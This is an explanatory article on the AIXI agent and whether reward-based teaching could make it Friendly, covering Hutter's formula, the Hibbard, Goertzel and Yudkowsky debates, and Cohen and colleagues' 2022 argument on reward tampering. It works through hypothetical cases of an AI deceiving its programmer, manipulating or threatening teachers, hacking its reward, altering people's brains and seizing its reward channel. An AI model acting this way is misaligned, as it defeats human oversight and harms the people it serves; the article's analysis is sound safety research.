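# AIXI and Friendliness: can a reward-maximising universal agent be made to act well?

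## What AIXI is and what "Friendly" means

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its world, and assumes only that some computer program could produce it. It uses experience to rule programs out, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it because its definition is precise enough for them to prove things about how an extremely capable reward maximiser would behave.

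A Friendly AI, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the term in 2001, is one whose actions are good for people and stay good however capable it becomes. AIXI does whatever brings in reward, and people could give out that reward, which raises the question of whether they could use it to make AIXI Friendly.

### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle of interaction, the agent sends out an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward, which together make up a percept. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its reward combines the state of its own body, such as battery level, with marks from a teacher. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player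 might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far, and the agent can use all of it to choose its next action. A policy is a rule that maps every possible history to an action. "Environment" here means everything the agent interacts with, including any people.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence, gives a simple example. In each cycle, the player guesses how many heads will show when a machine tosses two coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are strongly biased, a good player works this out after some rounds and changes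 its guess.

Legg and Hutter use a reward because a built-in goal would tie the agent to one task, and explaining a goal in words would assume that the agent already has a good command of language. They point out that explanation does not get far with dogs and cats, which are fairly intelligent animals. Reward avoids both problems because the agent's goal in the narrow sense is always to collect reward, but the reward can depend on anything, such as a game, a puzzle or a tidy kitchen.

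Hutter (2003) wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Steering the agent through its reward was therefore part of the design from early on.

### The formula

In Hutter's one-line version, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

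The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last cycle the agent counts. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right.

Each *q* is a computer program that serves as a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given a list of actions, it outputs a list of percepts. *U* is the universal computer that runs these programs. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the history so far, and groups them by the future they predict for each course of action. AIXI learns only by permanently eliminating any program that gets even one past percept wrong. Although each program is deterministic, AIXI can still model random environments, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce any computable pattern of noise.

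Usually many programs remain, and they make different predictions about what comes next. AIXI weights each one by 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. These starting weights are the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Hutter traces it to Epicurus's maxim that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts and Ockham's that one should prefer the simplest. Some such preference is hard to avoid because there are infinitely many programs, and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, nobody can average over infinitely many equally weighted environments.

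The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards from the current cycle to cycle *m*. This sum is the only thing in the formula that makes one future better than another.

The alternating sums and maxima turn all this into a plan. Each sum averages over the percepts that the environment might return, using the weights of the programs that predict them. Each maximum picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then. A chess engine searches much as AIXI does, alternating between its own best move and its opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over the environment's replies instead of assuming that the environment plays against it. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI performs that action, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation with the longer history.

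The remaining term, *m*, is the horizon. If *m* is fixed, the agent counts every reward up to that cycle equally and ignores all later ones. The usual alternative is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a constant factor for every cycle of delay. In an example from *Universal Intelligence* with a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles ahead counts for about 0.42, and the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Both options require choosing a time scale. A third option discounts the reward in cycle *i* by roughly 1/*i*², which makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. Hutter remarks that people also seem to plan for about as many years as they have already lived. He called the horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

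### An example with two programs

Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. (The formula skips this division, since it does not change which action comes out on top.)

The agent has two actions. Action A pays 1 if the first program is the true one and 0 if the second is. Action B pays 0.7 either way. If the horizon is a single cycle, the calculation is short:

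| | First program (0.8) | Second program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

AIXI takes action A. Suppose the reward is then 0, or the camera shows something that the first program ruled out. Either result eliminates the first program and leaves the second with all of the probability. Action A is now worth 0 and action B is still worth 0.7. AIXI switches to B at once, because one contradiction eliminates a program, however well it did before.

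The horizon can change which action AIXI chooses. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.85 instead of 0.7. With one cycle left, AIXI takes B, since A's expected reward is only 0.8. With two cycles left, it takes A, because the result shows which action to take next. If A gives 1, which happens with probability 0.8, the agent can take A again and get another 1. If A gives 0, it can switch to B. The expected total is 0.8 + (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 1.77, while starting with B teaches the agent nothing and leads to a total of 1.70. AIXI therefore explores without an added curiosity bonus, but only when the expected gain in later reward outweighs any immediate reward it gives up.

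The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs. Otherwise the example is faithful.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a score. Take an environment *μ* and work out the total reward that a policy *π* can expect in it, which is its value there. Then add up the values over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

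*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that computes it. To keep the sum finite, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is to be expected, because AIXI maximises the same kind of weighted average that the measure computes.

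An agent that is optimal on average can still do disastrously in a particular world. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and a first action of 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whichever action the agent chooses, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, and it does not know which world it is in. Hell is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover, and even unlimited intelligence would not let an agent new to its world avoid every trap.

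In another, milder example of his, exactly one of *N* possible answers earns a reward and nothing hints at which, so any agent may have to give *N* − 1 wrong answers before the right one.

Hutter could prove only that AIXI is Pareto optimal across all environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI also achieves the best average performance, but only relative to the prior that defines the average.

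### Why no computer can run it, and what AIXItl adds

AIXI has to know which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history, and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without printing the next percept. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody would know when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter had originally defined it, is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and the computer can't establish that they are tied, even though either would do. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin of the best avoids this problem, and it is limit-computable if the definition of value is also repaired.

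AIXItl is Hutter's computable version. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle, and these programs are policies, not environments. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. Without a check on these estimates, AIXItl would always follow the program with the most inflated one. So before the first cycle, it searches every proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate. In every cycle, it then runs all the remaining programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. A program that runs out of time gets an estimate of 0.

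Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. This comparison excludes any program without a provable estimate, however well it acts.

Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps, which is far too many to be practical. Even with *l* at 100 bits, there are about 10^30 programs to run, and the initial search for proofs usually takes more computation than that. Practical approximations lack the guarantee. The best known of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

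AIXItl matters here mainly because it shows that AIXI's behaviour does not depend on its being uncomputable. AIXItl still evaluates its programs by expected reward under the universal prior, so any problems or advantages of maximising reward carry over.

### How researchers regard AIXI now

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the far end of a scale of machine intelligence. It places human-level AI somewhere along the scale, superintelligence further on, and AIXI at the limit, which improving systems could approach but not reach. Its authors include Legg and Hutter, and most work at Google DeepMind, so a favourable view of the theory is to be expected.

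They are fairly open about its weaknesses, though. They write that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, that nobody has derived a practical algorithm from it that scales, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for an agent meant to be useful in this one. They also note that AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not in its own list of possible environments and cannot treat itself as part of the world. They warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. It is fairer to compare AIXI with the method that trained the model, or to compare the model with an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

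This makes AIXI a useful limiting case, though a poor forecast of any particular machine. If a method for making an AI behave well works only when the AI is not too clever, it should fail on AIXI.

### What "Friendly" means

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term covers all such systems, including those far beyond human ability. A safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false therefore does not count, since it will fail once the AI improves.

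The definition is also about behaviour. Yudkowsky says that the word does not imply any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. On this usage, AIXI would be Friendly if it reliably did what was good for people and went on doing it, even though it cares only about reward and not about anybody.

It is harder to say which behaviour is good for people, and Yudkowsky admits early in the book that he has not yet answered this. His glossary gives an intuitive definition of a Friendly AI as one that does what you ask as long as it hurts nobody else, and that causes no involuntary pain or death. One hard case he mentions is a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request. He also accepts that the right action depends on the facts. If people disagree about which side of the road to drive on only because they disagree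 about which side has fewer accidents, a Friendly traffic controller should find out which side does.

His fuller answer, which he called tentative, is that the AI should work from what nearly all humans share, not from its programmers' opinions. At a minimum, the result has to match human judgement wherever humans agree with one another. For example, he guesses that at least 95% of people would call an AI unFriendly if it exterminated humanity to solve a mathematical problem.

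One could spend a long time on the borderline cases. For AIXI the minimum is already demanding enough.

### Where people come into the formula

AIXI's formula has actions, percepts, programs, weights, a sum of rewards and a last cycle, but no term for anyone's welfare. People, like the weather, appear only inside the programs, as part of whatever produces the percepts. AIXI can learn a great deal about people from its observations, including what they want and what hurts them, but this knowledge changes its actions only if it changes the prediction of reward.

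In the version of the two-program example where A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.7, AIXI would still take A if A also injured a bystander and both programs correctly predicted the injury. This is because the injury is only an observation, and the bracket adds up only rewards.

AIXI will take B only if something else changes, such as the rewards or the prior. If the people in charge subtract 0.2 whenever someone gets hurt, and both programs predict this, then A is worth 0.6 and AIXI chooses B. Using a different universal computer would change the prior. The first program might then need 5 bits and the second only 3, which would swap their probabilities and cut the value of A to 0.2, though AIXI would spare the bystander only by luck. The horizon also matters, because AIXI ignores a penalty that arrives even one cycle after the horizon ends.

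In 2012 Hutter listed several open questions about AIXI, including whether a pure reward maximiser would be a psychopath or a friend. He suspected that the answers to many of these questions would depend on its upbringing. AIXI's formula lets us ask more precisely whether there is a choice of rewards, prior and horizon for which the action with the highest expected reward is also good for people, and whether this remains true once AIXI has learned exactly where its rewards come from.

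## The proposal to raise AIXI by reward, and the first objections

Hutter compares AIXI to the young of higher animals, which have few skills at birth and need long care in a safe place, but can then learn to do well almost anywhere. AIXI is the extreme case, so its teachers would have to choose its early experiences carefully and reward steps in the right direction. Hutter expects that even crude teachers would be good enough, as long as they tend to reward the right behaviour. Trusting a teacher would let AIXI learn faster, but he leaves open whether it would come to do so.

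In the early 2000s, two other researchers, Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel, argued more fully for using reward to teach machines good conduct. Both had in mind machines that someone might actually build, and neither based his plan on AIXI.

### Hibbard's reward for human happiness

Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought laws were the wrong tool because they are always ambiguous, and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them like a lawyer. But any learning machine needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Hibbard wanted to use those values to protect people, by making the machine want them to be happy.

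Under his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into a much more capable machine, where it would give positive rewards when people are happy and negative rewards when they are unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions would count towards its reward.

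AIXI could use such a recogniser, which would sit between the camera and the reward input.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. If the reward were average happiness, the machine could raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred to model the machine on a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. He worried even about a wish for human company, since people might want to be left alone.

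In a later version of the plan, Hibbard (2006) gave dead people the lowest possible happiness score and weighted unhappiness more heavily than happiness. He also wanted to combine people's scores in a way, such as averaging, that gave the machine no reason to change the number of people. To see why the score for the dead matters, suppose three people have happiness scores of −0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average is about 0.17. If the first person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.65, so the machine gains from the death. If the dead person counts as −1 instead, the average falls to 0.1 and the machine loses.

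In an email, Hibbard (2003) also asked that the teachers be well adjusted, publicly monitored, and screened in the way people in charge of major weapons are.

### Goertzel's view that developers learn by raising the system

Goertzel was building Novamente, a system he hoped would grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Goertzel (2002) described a component called the PleasureNode, which plays roughly the same role as pleasure signals in a brain. The system's simplest goal is to increase this node's activity.

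Programmers could wire some values directly into the node. For example, they could make its activity rise whenever the system created new patterns, which a program can measure. They could not do the same with human happiness, because a young system has no concept of it. Once the system had formed the concept, its mind would probably be so complicated that connecting the concept to the node by hand might distort both. Goertzel therefore favoured training. Teachers would directly raise the system's pleasure when it was in the company of living beings and happy people. After enough repetition, the system should come to value them.

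He thought it was "anybody's guess" whether the system would keep its original values after rewriting itself many times, though he expected abstract values to last longer than a specific rule such as "be good to humans". He wanted to experiment on systems of moderate, subhuman intelligence before anyone made firm claims. A decade later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness.

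### Dai's objection about the evaluator

The computer engineer Wei Dai had already raised a problem for any plan of this kind. Hutter had invited discussion of AIXI on a mailing list, and Dai (2002) replied that something has to evaluate the agent's decisions before rewarding them. In Hutter's model, this evaluator is part of the environment. Dai argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving what the rewards were for. He gave drug abusers as a human example. Assuming a sufficiently intelligent evaluator does not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to build it.

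The objection applies to Hibbard's recogniser and to Goertzel's teachers. It is a particular problem for AIXI, because no evaluator can beat AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Still, Dai did not prove that every weaker evaluator has a flaw worth exploiting. A very simple one, such as a machine that checks whether a sum is correct, might have none, although an agent could still tamper with the wire that carries its verdict.

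### The 2003 exchange on the AGI mailing list

In February 2003, Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about moral training on a mailing list for AGI researchers. Yudkowsky began by summarising Goertzel's view that people teach an AI morality by giving it the right feedback on moral questions. In this view, they can start with an informal theory and work out the deeper problems while they raise the AI.

Goertzel said that this was almost right but understated his uncertainty. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough, and accepted that a systematic one might be necessary. He expected to find out by experimenting, and thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

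Yudkowsky replied that experiments might not reveal the need for a theory until it was too late. He gave an example:

1. A programmer believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs can improve only at a slow, steady rate. The programmer therefore sees no harm in building a completely selfish AI.
2. While the AI is weak, it depends on the programmer for most of its information. The programmer tells it that cooperation is in its own interest, and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate.
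3. The AI cooperates because this pays. The programmer expected as much, and concludes that the lessons are working.
4. The AI becomes intelligent enough to see that the programmer is wrong. It can gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, and it can improve much faster than the programmer thinks. It also understands deception, which the programmer had to explain in order to explain why cooperation is useful.
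5. The AI hides its conclusions. It describes a future in which people and AIs grow rich together, and offers to design a far better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis.
6. A year later, the AI has turned the whole solar system into computing hardware.

Yudkowsky called this a "silent" failure. Nothing the programmer sees before the last step contradicts their expectations, so more experience of the same kind would only increase their confidence.

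The designer of an unfinished system can always answer such a story by saying that the finished system will be different. When Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement alone was not enough for Friendliness, for example, Hibbard replied that he was forgetting about temporal credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Yudkowsky therefore proposed AIXI as a test, because its definition is complete and nobody can defend an intuition about it by appealing to a feature they have yet to specify.

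Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not spotted this himself. Goertzel could carry on with Novamente, but he would have to admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself.

Goertzel did not accept the terms, because he had not thought hard about AIXI and was writing his emails quickly between more urgent jobs. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was poor evidence of what his whole team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. He agreed that a silent failure could happen, but he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough estimate of how likely it was.

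Yudkowsky answered that anyone who knows how to build a behaviour should be able to tell whether AIXI would have it, so a designer who could not see the danger in AIXI would not know how to keep it out of Novamente. He offered less support for his view of how likely a project was to end this way. He relied on a theory he had not published, and said nobody could formally prove that a project would end this way because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make.

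Goertzel was right that this gave him no reason to adopt any particular probability. His reply about AIXI is weaker, because knowing Novamente well would help him only if Novamente had some feature that prevented the failure, and he did not name one.

Yudkowsky's story also needs a small change to fit AIXI, because the selfish AI turns on its programmer when it becomes more intelligent, and AIXI's intelligence never increases. AIXI plans perfectly from the first cycle and lacks only knowledge. Its conduct would change once it learned enough about its teachers and its reward channel (the whole physical path by which people or machines decide and send the reward), or once it gained the means to act on what it knew.

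Suppose teachers give AIXI an average reward of 0.6 per cycle for good work, that control of the reward channel would give it 1 per cycle, and that a failed attempt to take control would end all reward. With 100 cycles left, good work is worth 60, and an attempt is worth 100 times its chance of success. If AIXI has to choose once and for all, it does good work as long as it estimates that chance at below 60%, and tries to take control once its estimate is higher. The teachers see only good work until then.

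The example assumes that AIXI can learn about its reward channel and gain control of it. Yudkowsky did not derive either assumption from the formula in this exchange. His one definite challenge for AIXItl in the same discussion involved copies of an agent playing against each other, and he said it had nothing to do with Friendliness.

### The dispute over smiling faces

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the happiness reward for several years. In May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that valued happy faces and voices could satisfy that value by drugging people or by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The reward would seem to work until the machine was able to replace people. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect happiness with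 family, food, freedom and worthwhile work. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The comparison assumes that he values only the sound. If that were true, the doll might be a reasonable choice. AIXI could have an excellent model of family life and still use it only to predict rewards.

Yudkowsky had no finished alternative. He told Hibbard that his own theory would remain incomplete until it specified how to teach the AI (Yudkowsky, 2003). By 2006 he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, apart from one piece of standard mathematics.

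That year Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure. It included a widely repeated and possibly apocryphal story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather in the training photographs happened to be correlated with the presence of tanks. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recogniser would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

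Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that any recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would not mistake a smiley face for a person. In 2004 he had also replaced the fixed recogniser with a design with two layers of learning. The first layer would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. The second would learn how to behave, with the happiness recognised by the first layer as its reward.

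Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example, but introducing it would have taken far too much space. He had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. He also argued that a young AI cannot make smiley faces by the billion, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they do not count. By the time it can make that many, people's frowns carry little weight against so many smiles.

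In a further reply, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people want. Any competent system can do the first, since a smiley face and a human smile produce different images. To illustrate the second, he imagined a training set of three human smiles labelled "plus" and twelve other items, such as dogs, cats and boats, labelled "minus". The AI later meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. A rule that puts only the human smiles in the plus group and a rule that puts all five there both fit the training set perfectly, and the new items have no labels to show which rule the teachers meant. He thought the 2004 design had the same problem, since the machine might build tiny speakers that chirped their agreement.

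Hibbard (2006) answered that reinforcement learning is a general framework rather than a particular algorithm, so the failure of one algorithm proves little about the framework. He argued that people understand one another because they mostly classify things alike, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to do the same if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

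AIXI shows that an agent can plan intelligently for a mistaken reward. Suppose engineers give it a fixed recogniser that scores smiley faces as happy people. AIXI can tell the two apart, and may even know that its makers would be horrified, but it makes the smiley faces if they bring in more reward. Yudkowsky, however, had shown only that a recogniser could learn the wrong rule. With better examples it might learn the right one, and Hibbard's two-layer design would let people keep correcting it.

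But correction works only while people's agreement is independent of the machine, and a machine whose reward depends on that agreement has a reason to influence it.

### Hutter's passage on manipulation and drugs

Hutter had already described this problem in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a short discussion of robots that can break down or run out of power, he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by threatening its teachers or manipulating them psychologically. He thought any successful AI would cause this problem, not just AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us.

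He added that AIXI might hack its reward signal directly where there are no people to manipulate. He thought it would probably resist doing so, for the same reason that most people do not take hard drugs. Hacking the signal would be unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

AIXI does not value survival for its own sake, so this argument works only if hacking reduces the total reward. The robot that can earn 0.6 per cycle for 100 cycles would collect 60. If it jams its reward at 1 but neglects its battery and stops working after 20 cycles, it collects only 20, so AIXI would leave the signal alone. If it can jam the reward and also keep its battery charged, it collects 100. Hutter's argument therefore covers only careless hacking, and he gave no corresponding reason why AIXI would refrain from manipulating people. In 2012 he still thought that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, but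 he referred readers to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 formal analysis.

Yudkowsky and Hutter later disagreed about Hutter's own opinion. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking to people at Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Hutter denied having said so and called these "mainly open questions". Yudkowsky stood by his recollection but said he might have misremembered.

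Hutter had proved theorems about how well AIXI performs compared with other policies, but nobody had proved that AIXI's best plan would involve manipulating a teacher, or that some training method would prevent this. Both sides relied on informal arguments.

The argument about manipulation did persuade Hibbard. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, cited Hutter's passage and admitted that an AI with his reward would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong but said it no longer mattered. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with an AI that earns rewards by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps or not. His earlier safeguards would not stop this. If the machine altered all three people in the happiness example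 so that they always scored 1, the average would be 1 without anyone dying or the machine mistaking a smiley face for a person.

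## What AIXI learns from a reward signal

Hibbard's recogniser and Goertzel's teachers were both fallible judges. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked whether a better judge would solve the problem. They imagined a judge that never makes a mistake and concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably still learn the wrong lesson.

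Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that giving high reward only for good work succeeds in practice with weak agents, but does not guarantee good work from an agent that collects as much reward as possible, as AIXI does. Such an agent would have to do good work if there were no other way to get the reward, but nobody can guarantee that there is no other way.

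### The box and the camera

In the 2022 example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right. Engineers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody has given the agent a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

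In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that nobody has shown convincingly where an instruction to make the world better would go in the program that chooses the agent's actions, though he does not think this is impossible. AIXI could read the instruction through its camera, but it would then be one more observation, and would matter only if it helped AIXI to predict reward.

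Suppose the agent works well for years. It helps to cure diseases, the number on the box goes up, and so does its reward. Two kinds of explanation fit this record equally well. The distal hypothesis, about something far from the agent's own computation, is that the reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis, about something nearer, is that the reward equals the number the camera sees. Another proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the digit-reading program sends down the wire.

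The agent can separate the first two by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera:

| | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step so far | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With the paper in place | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent gets a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a version of the argument for general readers, explains that the agent remembers that this reward matched the number the camera saw, not the number on the box, and from then on tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

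The agent has understood its situation correctly. Its reward always came through the camera, and the paper only revealed this. The engineers want it to treat the 1 as a false reading and go back to work, but AIXI's formula adds up whatever rewards arrive, without distinguishing true ones from false ones.

### Why a record of good deeds leaves the odds unchanged

AIXI considers programs, not sentences about boxes and cameras, so each hypothesis here stands for a whole family of programs. The probability of a hypothesis is its family's share of the total weight. Cohen and colleagues use the standard rule for updating such probabilities, which in slightly simplified notation is

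$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here *w*(*ν*) is the weight of hypothesis *ν* before any evidence, *h* is the history, and *P*<sub>*ν*</sub>(*h*) is the probability of that history under *ν*. The denominator sums over all the hypotheses so that the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose AIXI starts with a probability of 0.7 for the distal hypothesis and 0.3 for the proximal one. It does a good deed and gets a reward that both hypotheses predicted with certainty. The new probability of the distal hypothesis is 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7, and it is still 0.7 after a million such deeds. The probability would also stay the same if the predictions were uncertain, as long as both hypotheses gave each reward the same probability.

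AIXI still learns a great deal from the record, including which medicines work and what makes people's lives go better. It also rules out any hypothesis under which reward depends on, say, the day of the week. But it cannot use the record to distinguish between two hypotheses that have always made the same predictions.

### What the test is worth

AIXI will test them if it expects to gain from it. Suppose the test reduces its reward by 1 unit and 1,000 steps remain. Honest work yields 0.8 units a step, and a signal under AIXI's control would yield 1. For simplicity, assume the test takes no time and nobody reacts to it.

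| | Distal is true (0.7) | Proximal is true (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Test, then choose | 799 | 999 | 859 |

If the distal hypothesis is true, AIXI loses 1 unit and goes back to work. If the proximal one is true, it gains 0.2 a step for 1,000 steps. The expected gain from the test is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 units, against a loss of 1. AIXI runs the test even though it assigns more than twice the probability to the explanation the engineers intended.

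The test breaks even if the proximal hypothesis has a probability of only 1 in 200. With a probability of 0.3, the test is worthwhile if at least 17 steps remain. Cohen makes the same point in an online comment, writing that even if the intended reading is quite a bit more plausible, an agent with a long horizon and a test that sacrifices little reward would probably try the other one "just in case". But he told Hear This Idea that an agent should not bother with a test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about the next five rewards.

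An accident could have the same effect as a deliberate test. If a smudge on the lens turns a 3 into an 8, the reward differs from the number on the box, and AIXI permanently eliminates every program on which the two always match. Programs that allow for smudges remain, but to predict which wrong number arrived, they have to describe what the camera saw, so they already contain most of the proximal hypothesis.

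Cohen and colleagues write that the hypothesis that reward depends on a physical event, such as a key press, will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. That reason is not enough if the rewards have always matched the good deeds. Being true gives a hypothesis no advantage over a rival that has made the same predictions, so AIXI first needs a test or an accident in which reward and good deeds diverge. It seems very likely to get one over a long working life.

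### The six assumptions

The 2022 paper makes six assumptions about advanced agents in general, not just AIXI, and the worlds they act in. Most of these assumptions are about what is likely rather than certain. AIXI's definition determines whether some of them hold for AIXI.

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person can. AIXI meets this by definition, because it starts with every computable hypothesis.
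2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out. AIXI meets this by definition too, since its formula takes account of what it would learn from each action.
3. The agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. AIXI's definition leaves this open, because the answer depends on the lengths of the programs and on what AIXI has observed.
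4. The agent can test the two hypotheses cheaply. This depends on the environment and the horizon.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control over the reward. This depends on what AIXI's motors, screen or loudspeaker can affect.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. AIXI makes the best use of what it knows, but its definition does not guarantee this. A well-informed person might beat an AIXI that has only just been switched on.

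The first four assumptions lead to the test. The last two concern what happens if the agent then tries to keep control of its reward against people's wishes.

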